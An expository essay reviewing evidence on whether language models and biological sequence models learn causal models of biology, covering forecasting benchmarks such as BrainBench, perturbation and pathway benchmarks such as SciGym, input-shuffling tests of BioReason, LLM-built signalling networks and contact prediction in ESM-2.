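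Popular tests of biomedical knowledge often require little more than recall. Thapa, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained a classifier to separate questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that need only a remembered fact. Only 32.8% of the questions in 11 widely used sets needed several steps, and even those may have appeared with their answers in a model's training text.

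### Why a correct forecast can mislead

Testing a model only on papers published after its training ended makes contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, less likely but doesn't rule it out. A paper published in a journal in June may have been online as a preprint since the previous autumn, and its main finding may have appeared even earlier in a conference abstract.

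A model can also score well by learning only how common each outcome is. Suppose researchers delete one gene and find that the expression of 300 out of 10,000 other genes changes. A model that always predicts "no change" is right 97% of the time. Scoring by AUC fixes this problem, because a model that treats every gene alike gets 0.5. But some genes respond to almost any stress on a cell, and a model that ranked those genes highest could get a good AUC while ignoring which gene the researchers deleted.

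Many findings are also easy to guess, because researchers tend to run experiments they expect to work and journals tend to publish the ones that did. A model could therefore predict many results by assuming that they confirm whatever the paper's introduction suggests. A correct prediction is more informative when the result breaks the usual pattern, as it does when the lac repressor gene is deleted and glucose is present.

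### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early forecasting test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each abstract to report a substantially different result while remaining coherent. For example, if the real abstract reported that blocking a receptor impaired memory, the altered one might report that memory was unaffected. The test has 200 such pairs, and the task is to pick the real abstract in each.

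The researchers didn't put any questions to the models. They calculated each model's perplexity on both versions, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. Perplexity depends only on $L$, the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

The models averaged 81.4%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Their average rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from the fifth of people who claimed the most expertise on each item. Guessing gets half of these questions right on average, so we'd expect a score of 81.4% from somebody who knew 63% of the answers and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, the neuroscientists' 63.4% corresponds to knowing 27%.

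The models included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. The models tended to find the same items difficult (an average correlation of 0.75), but their difficulties matched people's only weakly (0.15). The models seem to have shared a source of information that people don't use much, which could be the breadth of their reading or regularities in how neuroscientists write abstracts.

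Luo and colleagues tested whether the models needed the whole abstract. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions. It also fell when the researchers kept the altered passages but mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using the background and methods of the particular study, and clumsy editing of the altered sentences probably can't explain most of their accuracy.

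Even with these controls, an abstract can hint at its result, because researchers write it after they know the result and choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that opens with evidence that a protein protects neurons will often go on to report protection. A model can pick up this hint without knowing anything else about the protein. This makes it easier to predict a result from an abstract than from the plan for an experiment.

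To check for memorisation, the researchers compared the model's perplexity on each abstract with how much zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink the text. If zlib compresses a text badly but a model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

That check can detect a famous speech that appears many times in the training data, but probably not a paper that appears once. When the researchers tested models whose training articles they knew, the results for those articles largely overlapped with the results for articles outside the training data. Luo and colleagues may be right to suggest that models store papers as general patterns and not word for word. But a model needs only a slightly lower perplexity on the real abstract to choose it, and having trained on a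 preprint once might be enough to produce that difference.

A comparison by publication date is somewhat more reassuring about memorization. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier abstracts were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022, and its score on BrainBench improved. The extra training could have taught the model more about the brain, more about how abstracts in the field usually go, or both.

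### Training on reversed text

The same group later trained language models on reversed scientific text. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that these models did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on text in the normal order. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that can process text whether or not it has the structure of human language.

This might seem to show that the models weren't forecasting anything, because a model that reads backwards encounters the conclusion before the experiment. But we should expect the two directions to agree. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the product is the same from either end:

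$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) \;=\; p(w_1,\dots,w_T) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{t+1},\dots,w_T)$$

Two perfect predictors, one for each direction, would therefore give every abstract the same perplexity and always choose the same version.

Suppose a model trains on 100 short papers. Fifty describe deleting a repressor, and 45 of these report that the target gene's expression rose. The other 50 describe deleting an activator, and 5 of these report a rise. The rest report a fall. For a new paper about deleting a repressor, a forward model gives "rose" a probability of 45/50, or 0.9, and "fell" a probability of 0.1. A backward model processes the result before the deletion, so it gives "rose" and "fell" a probability of 0.5 each, then gives "repressor" a probability of 0.9 after "rose" and 0.1 after "fell". Both models therefore assign the version of the paper with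 "rose" nine times the probability of the version with "fell".

The reversed-text result is therefore compatible with the models knowing a lot of neuroscience. It also shows that a high score requires relational knowledge, meaning knowledge of which methods and results go together. A model might know more than this, but BrainBench wouldn't measure it. A test of the causal claim needs cases in which associations give the wrong answer, such as the lac operon colony that someone has dyed blue.

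### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Perturbation experiments are a more direct test, because each question specifies an intervention. Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, PerturbQA, is based on experiments in which researchers reduced the expression of one gene in human cells and measured the expression of the others. The model has to predict whether an unseen perturbation changes a second gene's expression and, if so, in which direction. Another task is to describe what a group of related genes has in common.

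Wu and colleagues found that language models prompted in standard ways did poorly, as did existing perturbation models. Their own method, in which a language model summarises what is known about the genes and retrieves related experiments before answering, matched or beat the best alternatives. As with GenePT, this success may depend mostly on knowledge of which genes are similar.

*SC-Arena* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, using 138 genetic interventions from two published experiments. The model receives a description of the intervention and a "cell sentence" for undisturbed cells, which lists their genes in order of expression. It has to name the genes whose expression rises or falls and write the cell sentence for the altered cells. A second language model, which has the measured result and database entries about the genes, rates each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers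 convert these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100.

The table compares this task with two others from the same benchmark, naming a cell's type and answering questions based on research papers.

| Model | Perturbation | Cell type | Questions from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.4 | 21.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | **37.5** | 31.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.9 | 37.5 | **74.5** |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
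| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.2 | **40.8** | 70.9 |
| Cell-o1, trained for single-cell tasks | 24.2 | 34.1 | 64.1 |

The best score for perturbations was 37.5, equivalent to an average rating of less than 2 out of 5. Larger Qwen3 models were better at naming cell types but no better at predicting perturbations. Zhao and colleagues describe the models as fluent but not faithful because the models did best on the tasks that depend most on language. Three models trained on cell data scored even lower, between 21.6 and 26.0, although results for such models depend heavily on how researchers score them.

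The score of 37.5 is hard to interpret in absolute terms. The judge uses databases of gene functions to assess whether an answer is plausible, so a model might earn partial credit for naming well-known genes that didn't respond. The main results also don't include a simple baseline, such as listing the same commonly responsive genes every time, so the models' answers may be no better than such a list.

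The models had probably trained on the papers that describe the two experiments, which date from 2016 and 2019. Zhao and colleagues checked for leakage only in the task of naming cell types, but leakage would normally raise the perturbation scores, so it can't explain low ones, and the models' true ability may be even lower. Papers seldom list every gene that responded to every intervention, because that information is usually in data files. A model therefore has to infer most of the answer, and none of these models inferred it well. Newer models may do better.

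### Do combined systems use the DNA?

Text may not contain enough information to predict what a particular mutation does. One remedy is to join a language model to a model trained on DNA or proteins, as *BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) does with DNA. A DNA model, whose weights stay fixed, turns a DNA sequence into embeddings, and a trained layer converts these into the format of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes the converted embeddings together with the question.

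The researchers tested the system on two kinds of question. In one, it receives a normal sequence, a mutated one, and text about the gene and its pathway, and has to name the disease the mutation causes. In the other, it receives the two sequences and text naming only the gene and chromosome, and has to decide whether a mutation in a protein-coding region is harmful. The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B as the language model and Evo 2 as the DNA model.

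| System | Name the disease | Harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 90.0% | 49.0% |
| DNA model alone | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Both | 95.2% | **80.2%** |
| Both, after reinforcement learning | **98.3%** | not given |

The rise from 49% to 80% is the most striking result, but 49% is no better than chance. The combined system scored 10 points higher than the DNA model alone, which is still a substantial improvement. On the disease questions, adding the DNA model without reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 5.2 points, or 15 of the 290 test questions.

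Better scores don't show that the combined system used the DNA. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested whether six systems that give biological data to a language model use that data, by changing one input and keeping everything else the same. For BioReason, they shuffled the letters of the DNA sequences, which destroys any gene or mutation in them, but left the accompanying text intact. They did the same with the protein sequence in BioReason-Pro, a later system that joins Qwen3 to the protein model ESM3.

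| System | Measure | Intact input | Shuffled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | accuracy in naming the disease | 0.847 | **0.847** |
| BioReason-Pro | protein function score | 0.855 | **0.856** |
| ChatNT | accuracy in finding one kind of splice site in DNA | 0.988 | 0.502 |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | accuracy in naming the cell type | 0.446 | 0.351 |

F-max, the protein function score, combines the share of predicted functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that the system predicted. Prot2Text-V2 and CellWhisperer, which are not in the table, also depended on their biological data.

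Shuffling the DNA changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers, so the DNA had some influence on the output. But shuffling corrected as many answers as it made wrong, so overall accuracy stayed the same. Removing the gene's name from the text lowered accuracy more than any other change to the input.

Cai and colleagues summarise this result by saying that BioReason and BioReason-Pro were as accurate with shuffled biological inputs as with intact ones, but only one of each model's inputs was shuffled. BioReason still had the gene's name and a description of its pathway. BioReason-Pro still had a list of likely functions that another program, GO-GPT, had predicted from the intact protein sequence, and this list gave it much of the information in the sequence.

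Random sequences don't resemble natural DNA, so a system might learn to ignore them as noise. Fang and colleagues therefore also combined real inputs that contradicted each other. When BioReason received the DNA from one case and the text from another, its answer matched the text 97.9% of the time. When GO-GPT's predictions conflicted with BioReason-Pro's other inputs, BioReason-Pro's answer agreed with the predictions 99.7% of the time.

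Suppose a system receives the DNA sequence of the lac repressor gene, together with text that names the gene and describes the lac operon. If it predicts high expression of the operon without lactose whenever the text mentions a mutation in the repressor gene, it will often be right. But some mutations leave the protein unchanged, and the system can identify those only from the DNA sequence. A system that gives the same answer for every mutation has learned to associate the gene's name with an outcome.

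The disease questions made this shortcut easy. The 1,449 questions used only 186 different texts, and for all but 165 of the questions, the text was always paired with the same disease. BioReason could therefore answer most of them without using the DNA, by learning which disease went with each text. The shuffling result thus partly reflects a weakness in the benchmark.

Fang and colleagues also used linear probes to check whether the DNA model's embeddings contained useful information. On the 165 questions where the text didn't determine the answer, a probe on the embeddings was right 73.6% of the time and a predictor that used only the text was right 70.8% of the time. The difference is about five questions, all from a single gene, PRNP, so this is weak evidence that BioReason failed to use valuable information in the embeddings.

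The evidence is stronger for BioReason-Pro. Researchers compared proteins from the same family that differed in whether they bind DNA. A probe on the ESM3 embeddings distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, while BioReason-Pro's AUC was 0.74. As in the board-game experiments, a probe can find information that the model makes little use of.

### Explanations that don't match the input

Fallahpour and colleagues present BioReason's written reasoning as one of its strengths because biologists can follow how it reaches an answer. In their example, the system correctly names amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as the result of a mutation in the gene PFN1. In a ten-step explanation, it first identifies a change from C to G in the DNA, then describes how the damaged protein disrupts the cell's internal skeleton and eventually kills motor neurons.

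Fang and colleagues checked the first step of such explanations on 145 questions held out from training. After reinforcement learning, BioReason described the mutation as a change from T to C every time, even when they shuffled the DNA. That description was right for only 7.2% of the mutations that replaced one letter with another. The later steps may still be biologically sound, but the system could have produced them from the gene's name.

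They then trained BioReason to identify the altered letters. On the held-out questions, it got 67.1% right with intact DNA and 12.2% with shuffled DNA, so it had begun to use the sequence. But nearly all of those questions used sequences that had also appeared in training. On new sequences its accuracy was 14.8%, hardly better than the 11.1% it would have got by always giving the most common change. Its accuracy at naming diseases still depended very little on the DNA.

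### Reconciling the two BioReason results

The shuffling experiment doesn't show that the rise from 49% to 80% was an illusion, because Fang and colleagues didn't test the questions about harmful mutations. They also used versions of BioReason that another team had trained, because the original researchers hadn't released theirs. Their main result came from a version whose language model had 1.7 billion parameters, whereas the 80% came from one with 4 billion.

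The DNA probably did matter for the questions about harmful mutations. All the test mutations were on chromosome 8, and all the training mutations were on other chromosomes, so the system couldn't have learned during fine-tuning which of the tested genes usually had harmful mutations. The choice of DNA model also mattered, since the same language model scored 80% with Evo 2 but only 61% with the Nucleotide Transformer. Shuffling the DNA in this task would be a simple way to confirm that the system used it.

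Cai and colleagues draw a reasonable distinction between the two tasks. They argue that a DNA model adds little when the language model has already learned the answer from text, but otherwise limits what the combined system can predict. The second claim is difficult to test with these scores, because the combined system scored 10 points higher than the DNA model alone. The language model may have contributed knowledge about genes, or it may only have extracted more of the information already in the DNA model's embeddings than Fallahpour and colleagues' small classifier did.

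An accurate combined system is weak evidence that its language model has a world model of biology. In the disease task, most of the answers could come from the names in the text. In the task where the DNA seems to matter, the language model on its own did no better than chance.

### Deciding where a correct answer came from

Similar problems arise when a language model uses other programs as tools. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that interpreted a genetic variant linked to LDL cholesterol. It named SORT1 as the gene responsible and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA changes. Researchers established in 2010 that SORT1 is the right gene, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent also reported that the variant reduced SORT1's expression, whereas experiments had found an increase. The agent may well have reproduced the gene's name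 from the literature and then cited the tool as support. A test that checked only the gene's name would have marked the answer correct.

Attribution is harder still when people and a model work on a discovery together. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

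If Claude had those findings when it made its contribution, they would have come from a user, and no check of training data could detect that kind of contamination. Claude might still have contributed something important, such as a connection the biologists had missed or an experiment they hadn't considered. But producing a hypothesis from published work alone would be much stronger evidence of a world model than completing one that a research group had nearly reached.

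The full record of the exchanges would help separate these possibilities, especially if it showed what Claude proposed before it received each finding. Readers would need to weigh even a clear success against the proposals that failed, because a model that suggests a hundred functions for unfamiliar enzymes may get one right by luck. They can't calculate its error rate from an announcement of the one success.

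## Testing language models on simulated and curated pathways

Biologists can measure what happens when they delete a gene, but they can't look up the complete set of reactions that caused the result. A mathematical model of a pathway specifies every reaction, so the correct answer is known, as it is for a board game or a street map. Researchers can change such a model, run it on a computer, and compare the result with a language model's prediction.

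### A pathway written as equations

Suppose an enzyme E binds a molecule S to form a complex ES, which then releases a product P:

$$E + S \rightleftharpoons ES \rightarrow E + P$$

Each arrow has a speed that depends on the concentrations, written in square brackets, and on a constant. The equations for S and P are

$$\frac{d[S]}{dt} = -k_{\text{on}}[E][S] + k_{\text{off}}[ES], \qquad \frac{d[P]}{dt} = k_{\text{cat}}[ES]$$

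A computer can use the starting concentrations and the three constants to calculate every concentration at any later time. The concentrations are the system's state, and the equations determine how it changes.

BioModels, a public repository, holds more than a thousand models of this kind, which curators have checked against published papers. Most describe signalling inside cells, metabolism or gene regulation. All of them share a standard file format, so the same program can run them.

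### How SciGym works

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, turned 350 BioModels files into a benchmark called SciGym. For each task, they delete all the reactions from a file and give the language model the rest, including the list of molecules and their starting concentrations. The language model has to work out the missing reactions.

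The language model has up to 20 rounds. In each round it can request an experiment, write Python code to analyse the data, or do both. In the main tests it can run the system unchanged or alter the starting concentrations of molecules it chooses. SciGym then simulates the hidden system and returns the concentration of every molecule over time, without measurement noise. Before submitting a final version, the language model can simulate its own draft and compare the results with those from the hidden system.

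Duan and colleagues score the submitted reactions by comparing them with the deleted ones. A reaction counts as correct if it has the right reactants and products. A stricter score also requires the right modifiers, which are molecules that change a reaction's speed without being used up. Both scores are reported as F1, which combines the share of proposed reactions that are correct with the share of true reactions that the model found. A separate score measures how far the simulated concentrations $\hat{y}_i$ are from the true ones $y_i$ at N points in time, averaged over all the molecules:

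$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|}$$

The error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

An example from the paper's appendix shows that a draft can match the observed curve and still be wrong. S1 turns into S2 at a rate of 0.1 × [S1] × [M], where M is a modifier with a constant concentration of 5. If S1 starts at 10, it falls to 6.07 after one unit of time. A draft that leaves out M and sets the rate at 0.5 × [S1] gives exactly the same curve. Only an experiment that changes M can reveal the mistake. If the experimenter doubles M, S1 falls to 3.68, but the draft still predicts 6.07.

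### SciGym scores

Duan and colleagues tested six models on the 137 smallest systems, which have no more than about ten reactions each.

| Model | Simulation error (lower is better) | Reactions, ignoring modifiers (F1) | Reactions with modifiers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **0.32** | **0.34** | **0.18** |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
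| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Results got worse as the systems grew. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the simulation error rose from close to 0.1 with 2 reactions to 0.55 with 10. Duan and colleagues didn't test any model on the benchmark's 213 larger systems, which have up to 400 reactions. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

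The models had the most trouble identifying modifiers. For one system with eight reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed four, all with the right reactants and products but only one with the right modifiers as well. Across all the systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 43.5% of the links between reactants and products but only 4.2% of those between reactants and modifiers. GPT-4.1 found no links between reactants and modifiers. This weakness matters for gene regulation, where proteins such as the lac repressor act as modifiers.

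The simulation error can also be low when the mechanism is wrong. In another system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 0.0002, although it got none of the reactions right. Either a different set of reactions produced the same curves, or the concentrations changed so little that almost any set would have fitted. When Duan and colleagues slightly altered the starting concentrations after a model had submitted its answer, the average error rose for every model. They conclude that the proposed systems partly overfit the data from the experiments the models had chosen.

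The two Gemini models did slightly better when they could also run a more powerful experiment, removing a molecule and all its reactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stricter F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.12 to 0.14. A perfect score may be impossible on some systems because the permitted experiments don't always provide enough information to determine every reaction.

### Networks written from memory

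SciGym gives a language model data, whereas Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, gave language models only a list of genes and asked which genes act on which others. They compared the answers with three signalling networks that researchers had built by hand from the literature. These networks describe how heart muscle cells enlarge, how fibroblasts (cells that produce scar tissue) become active, and how heart cells respond to stretching.

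The study tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model worked through the list 20 genes at a time, naming direct interactions and labelling each as stimulation or inhibition. The researchers repeated this ten times for every model and network. They then used the Netflux software to convert the interactions into equations, simulated the networks, and compared the results with published experiments. The ranges in the table run from the worst of the three language models to the best.

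| Network | Curated reactions recovered | Experiments predicted by the models' networks | Experiments predicted by the curated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle growth | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Response to stretching | 29–65% | 6–15% | 78% |

The models did well on the binding of signals to their receptors and on pathways that many kinds of cell share. They did worse on the later steps, in which proteins switch genes on or off in a particular kind of cell. Tewari and colleagues suggest that this is because the curated networks come from experiments with specific cell types, while a language model presumably draws on the whole literature. This pattern fits relational knowledge better than a model of a heart cell. In the heart muscle network, the three models missed 33 of the 191 curated connections in all 30 attempts.

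The low scores for predicting experiments are not very surprising, because a single missing reaction can stop a signal. The simulation then predicts no effect, which is wrong whenever the experiment found one. If a signal passes through five reactions and a language model recovers each with a probability of 0.6, it recovers the whole chain only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). This estimate is rough because it assumes that omissions are independent, and real omissions cluster.

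The researchers first removed every interaction that wasn't in the curated network, so missing or faulty connections in these simulations could only come from omissions. When they put the extra interactions back, predictions improved substantially for fibroblasts, but for the other networks they barely improved or even got worse.

Netflux ran all the simulations, so the scores don't show what the language models themselves would have predicted. A model might correctly answer that the hormone angiotensin II makes heart muscle cells grow, yet leave one of the intermediate reactions out of its network. Asking the model directly about the same 114 heart muscle experiments would show whether it predicts the outcomes better than its network does.

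The researchers also tested the central metabolism of *E. coli*, where the models recovered 42 to 60 of 66 reactions. They then simulated whether a cell could grow on each of 14 foods, such as glucose or acetate, with only the recovered reactions plus the transport and other steps that no gene in the list accounted for. Most of the networks either had no workable solution or predicted no growth on any food, but a few from Gemini and Claude were nearly as accurate as the curated network.

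Missing steps explain some of this. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, left out two steps in the breakdown of glucose. The scoring was also more lenient than the simulation. A reaction counted as recovered even if the language model had wrongly marked it as irreversible, whereas in the simulation that label would stop the reaction from running backwards when the cell needed it to.

### What the reviewers questioned

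One reviewer thought three networks were too few, so Tewari and colleagues added the *E. coli* test. The reviewer also pointed out that giving the models exactly the right genes makes the task easier than real research, where nobody knows in advance which genes matter. The researchers replied that biologists can't say for certain which genes don't belong in a network. This is a fair point about real biology, but it leaves open whether the models would connect irrelevant genes as readily as relevant ones.

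Another objection was that the study originally reported how many curated reactions the models found but not how many they invented, so the researchers added measures of false positives. Ordinary accuracy isn't useful here, because the curated heart muscle network contains only 191 of 11,236 possible connections, and a model that proposed none would be 98% accurate. On more informative measures, Gemini invented far fewer connections than Claude or GPT. Some of the connections counted as invented may be real interactions that the curators missed or that biologists discovered later, so they aren't necessarily all errors.

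The reviewer also doubted that simulations with so many adjustable constants mean anything. The researchers answered that they hadn't fitted the constants to the test experiments, and that the curated networks had already predicted the results of experiments not used to build them. This answers the objection for the curated networks, but less completely for the language models' networks, whose constants came from the curated ones.

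The second reviewer asked for newer models. The study's first version, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, had reported that older models recovered 24% to 58% of the reactions. The newer models in the final version recovered 24% to 65%, raising the best score by 7 percentage points.

### Recalling, inferring and simulating

A language model could do well on tests like these by recalling a pathway from its training text, inferring one from data with the help of code, or simulating one internally. Simulating a pathway internally means working out what a set of reactions will do without running a program. Tewari and colleagues mainly tested recall. SciGym tests a mix of recall and inference. Its models can run simulations in Python, so they never need to simulate anything internally. For each ability, the table gives a task that would isolate it.

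| Ability | Task | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | List a named pathway's reactions, without data | Include pathways that few texts describe |
| Inference | Recover a hidden pathway from experiments | Hide the names and alter a reaction |
| Internal simulation | Predict what a fully described pathway will do, without code | Use new names and new numbers |

The simplest way to check whether a language model can recall a causal network is to ask it to list the network's arrows. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) did this for several named networks. The model reproduced ASIA, a small textbook network about lung disease, almost perfectly. For a network about football betting, two of the 15 arrows it listed were right, and for one about property investment, none were. A good score on ASIA would therefore be weak evidence that the model could infer a network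 from data.

Language models' recall of biological pathways is far from complete. *Exposing the Molecular Reaction Blind Spots of LLMs with PathwayQA* tests nine models on protein pathways from Reactome, a curated database, and reports that all nine struggled.

Every model in SciGym did better with experiments than without them, which suggests that the models inferred something from the data. But in the version without experiments, the models also lost their tools, including the simulator they could use to check a draft, so part of the improvement may have come from the tools. Letting a model keep the simulator but not the data would separate the two effects.

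The inference may also come from software other than the language model. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a system in which language models propose possible mechanisms and the system runs the experiments for which the proposals' predictions differ most. It recovered the correct formula for 35.1% of 57 simulated enzyme reactions and the exact network for 31.1% of 45 simulated gene networks. In the enzyme tasks, it had to discover which of seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, affected the reaction. The main language model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and dated, and a symbolic regression program did much of the fitting of formulas to the data. The scores therefore measure the combined system and don't show how much biology the language model has learned.

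Internal simulation is the closest of these abilities to a state model, and none of these studies isolates it. A researcher could describe every reaction in an invented pathway and ask how removing one molecule would affect another. Recall wouldn't help because the pathway is invented, and the researcher could lengthen it to see where predictions begin to fail. The researcher could also compare answers with and without written reasoning. A model that succeeds only when it can write out each step is using the written text to keep track of the state, and may not represent the whole system in its activations at any one time.

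### Hiding the names

Duan and colleagues tried to prevent recall in SciGym by deleting notes and author details from the files, shuffling their contents, and replacing internal labels with random codes. But they kept the names of the molecules so that the models could identify them. A language model that sees the names of a growth factor and its receptor can guess that they bind before it runs any experiment. Running the same tasks with the names hidden would show how much the names help.

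*LLM-ACES* (2026) did something similar for equations that describe how systems change over time. Many of these equations are well known enough to appear in training data. The researchers replaced the names of systems and variables with generic labels such as $x_0$ and $x_1$, and left the data unchanged. The task became harder for Qwen3-32B, whose normalised squared error levelled off at around 10⁻⁴. That error is still small, so the model could fit the data without the names, although they had been helping it.

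When a test hides names and properties together, it is hard to tell how the names helped the model. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removes them in stages, as five language models choose experiments to improve proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. One version of the prompt gives the full names and properties of the options, another replaces the names with generic labels but keeps the properties, and a third removes both. If a model does worse as soon as the names are removed, it was probably remembering particular substances or published data. If it does worse only when the properties are removed too, it was using more general chemical knowledge.

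Researchers can also make recall unnecessary instead of impossible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark about catalysts, gives AI agents a list of possible mechanisms. In one, the catalyst gradually stops working on its own, and in another, the reaction's product disables it. The agent must devise an experiment that distinguishes them, such as adding extra product at the start.

*EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover hidden mechanisms by experimenting. Ten of its 26 problems come from neuroscience. It restricts web searches so that agents can't look up the answers, but a model could still recall what it read in training.

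### Changing a reaction

A stronger control changes the system so that the textbook answer is wrong. According to Kabra and colleagues, an earlier physics benchmark, NewtonBench, does this: it tests whether models can discover laws that differ from the real ones. The same idea would work for a biological pathway such as the lac operon.

Suppose a researcher simulates an operon in which the effect of lactose is reversed, so that the repressor binds the DNA only when lactose is present. Without glucose, cells with the repressor now have high expression when lactose is absent and low expression when it is present. The other six rows of the table stay the same, because glucose still keeps expression low and a missing repressor still can't block expression. A language model that repeated the textbook answers would get 6 of the 8 rows right, so the researcher should score the two altered rows separately.

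A test with meaningless names and invented reactions removes the biology that a language model might have learned from text. A model that passed would be good at reasoning about an unfamiliar system, which is valuable but doesn't require training on biology papers.

One solution is to keep the real names, state the alteration in the prompt, and leave the rest of the pathway unexplained. For the altered operon, the only explanation in the prompt would be that the repressor now needs lactose to bind. The model would have to combine this fact, which contradicts its training text, with what it has learned about glucose and the activator. Success on many such changes, in pathways where no paper describes the altered version, would be evidence for a causal model. The test would require no new laboratory experiments, as long as the simulation predicts the altered system correctly.

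### When the answer key is wrong

That last condition matters because a curated pathway is also a theory and may be incomplete. The simplified lac operon table, for example, ignores a culture's history. Duan and colleagues also left 567 of the 1,096 curated models out of SciGym because those models contained extra rules or sudden events, which the benchmark couldn't handle well. Unlike real cells, the remaining systems are complete, free of noise and fully visible.

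Recovering a hidden SciGym system would therefore show that a language model can find the theory used to generate some data. It would not show whether that theory describes a cell, which the people who built the theory had to test with experiments.

The experiments that Tewari and colleagues collected give some idea of how often the curated networks are wrong. The heart muscle network mispredicts 6 of 114 experiments, and the stretching network mispredicts more than a fifth of 171. The mispredicted experiments are useful for testing language models. A model that made the same wrong predictions as the curated network would score well for agreeing with it, but would have learned the biologists' mistakes along with their knowledge. A model that predicted the measured results would have captured something about the cells that the biologists had missed, unless it had read those results in the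 published papers.

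## Evidence from models trained on molecular and cell data

People who argue that text models learn biology often cite evidence from models trained on measurements. A protein model that learns to fill in missing amino acids can also predict which parts of the folded protein touch, and a DNA model's activations reflect how closely species are related. The argument is that if a model can learn this much from raw sequences, it should learn even more from papers that explain the biology. One clear advantage of this evidence over tests of text models is that the protein model can't have copied the answer from its training data, because a protein sequence doesn't state which amino acids touch.

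But most of these models don't train in the way a chatbot's underlying model does.

| Model | Tokens | What training rewards | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | amino acids | filling in hidden amino acids | about 65 million protein sequences |
| Evo 2 | nucleotides | predicting the next nucleotide | over 9 trillion nucleotides |
| Geneformer (largest version) | genes, ranked by expression | filling in hidden genes | about 104 million human cells |
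| scGPT | genes with expression values | filling in hidden expression values | about 33 million human cells |
| C2S-Scale | text, including lists of gene names | predicting the next token | cells written as sentences, with biological text |

### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so two amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching. Biologists call such a pair a contact. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge, position 90 has a negative one, and the attraction between them helps hold the fold together. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would push the two apart, and natural selection would tend to remove it unless position 90 became positive. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Biologists call this co-evolution, and they used it to predict contacts before protein language models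 existed.

*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (2022) introduced ESM-2, which trains by masked prediction. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{/M})$$

Here $x$ is a protein, $M$ is the set of hidden positions, and $x_{/M}$ is everything left visible. In the example, a model will predict position 20 more accurately if it uses position 90. Learning which positions vary together directly reduces the loss, although the formula has no term for shape.

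Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, measured how much of this the model ESM-2 had learned. They changed each position of a protein to each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. They treated pairs of positions that strongly influenced each other as predicted contacts. Because this method never uses a known structure, it shows what the model learned from masked prediction alone.

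For a protein with L amino acids, the researchers took the L/2 strongest predicted contacts between positions more than 24 apart and checked them against the experimental structure. Over 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% were real contacts. A linear model that estimates co-evolution separately for each family of related proteins got 67%. A predictor that other researchers had trained on known contacts using ESM-2's attention patterns got 87%.

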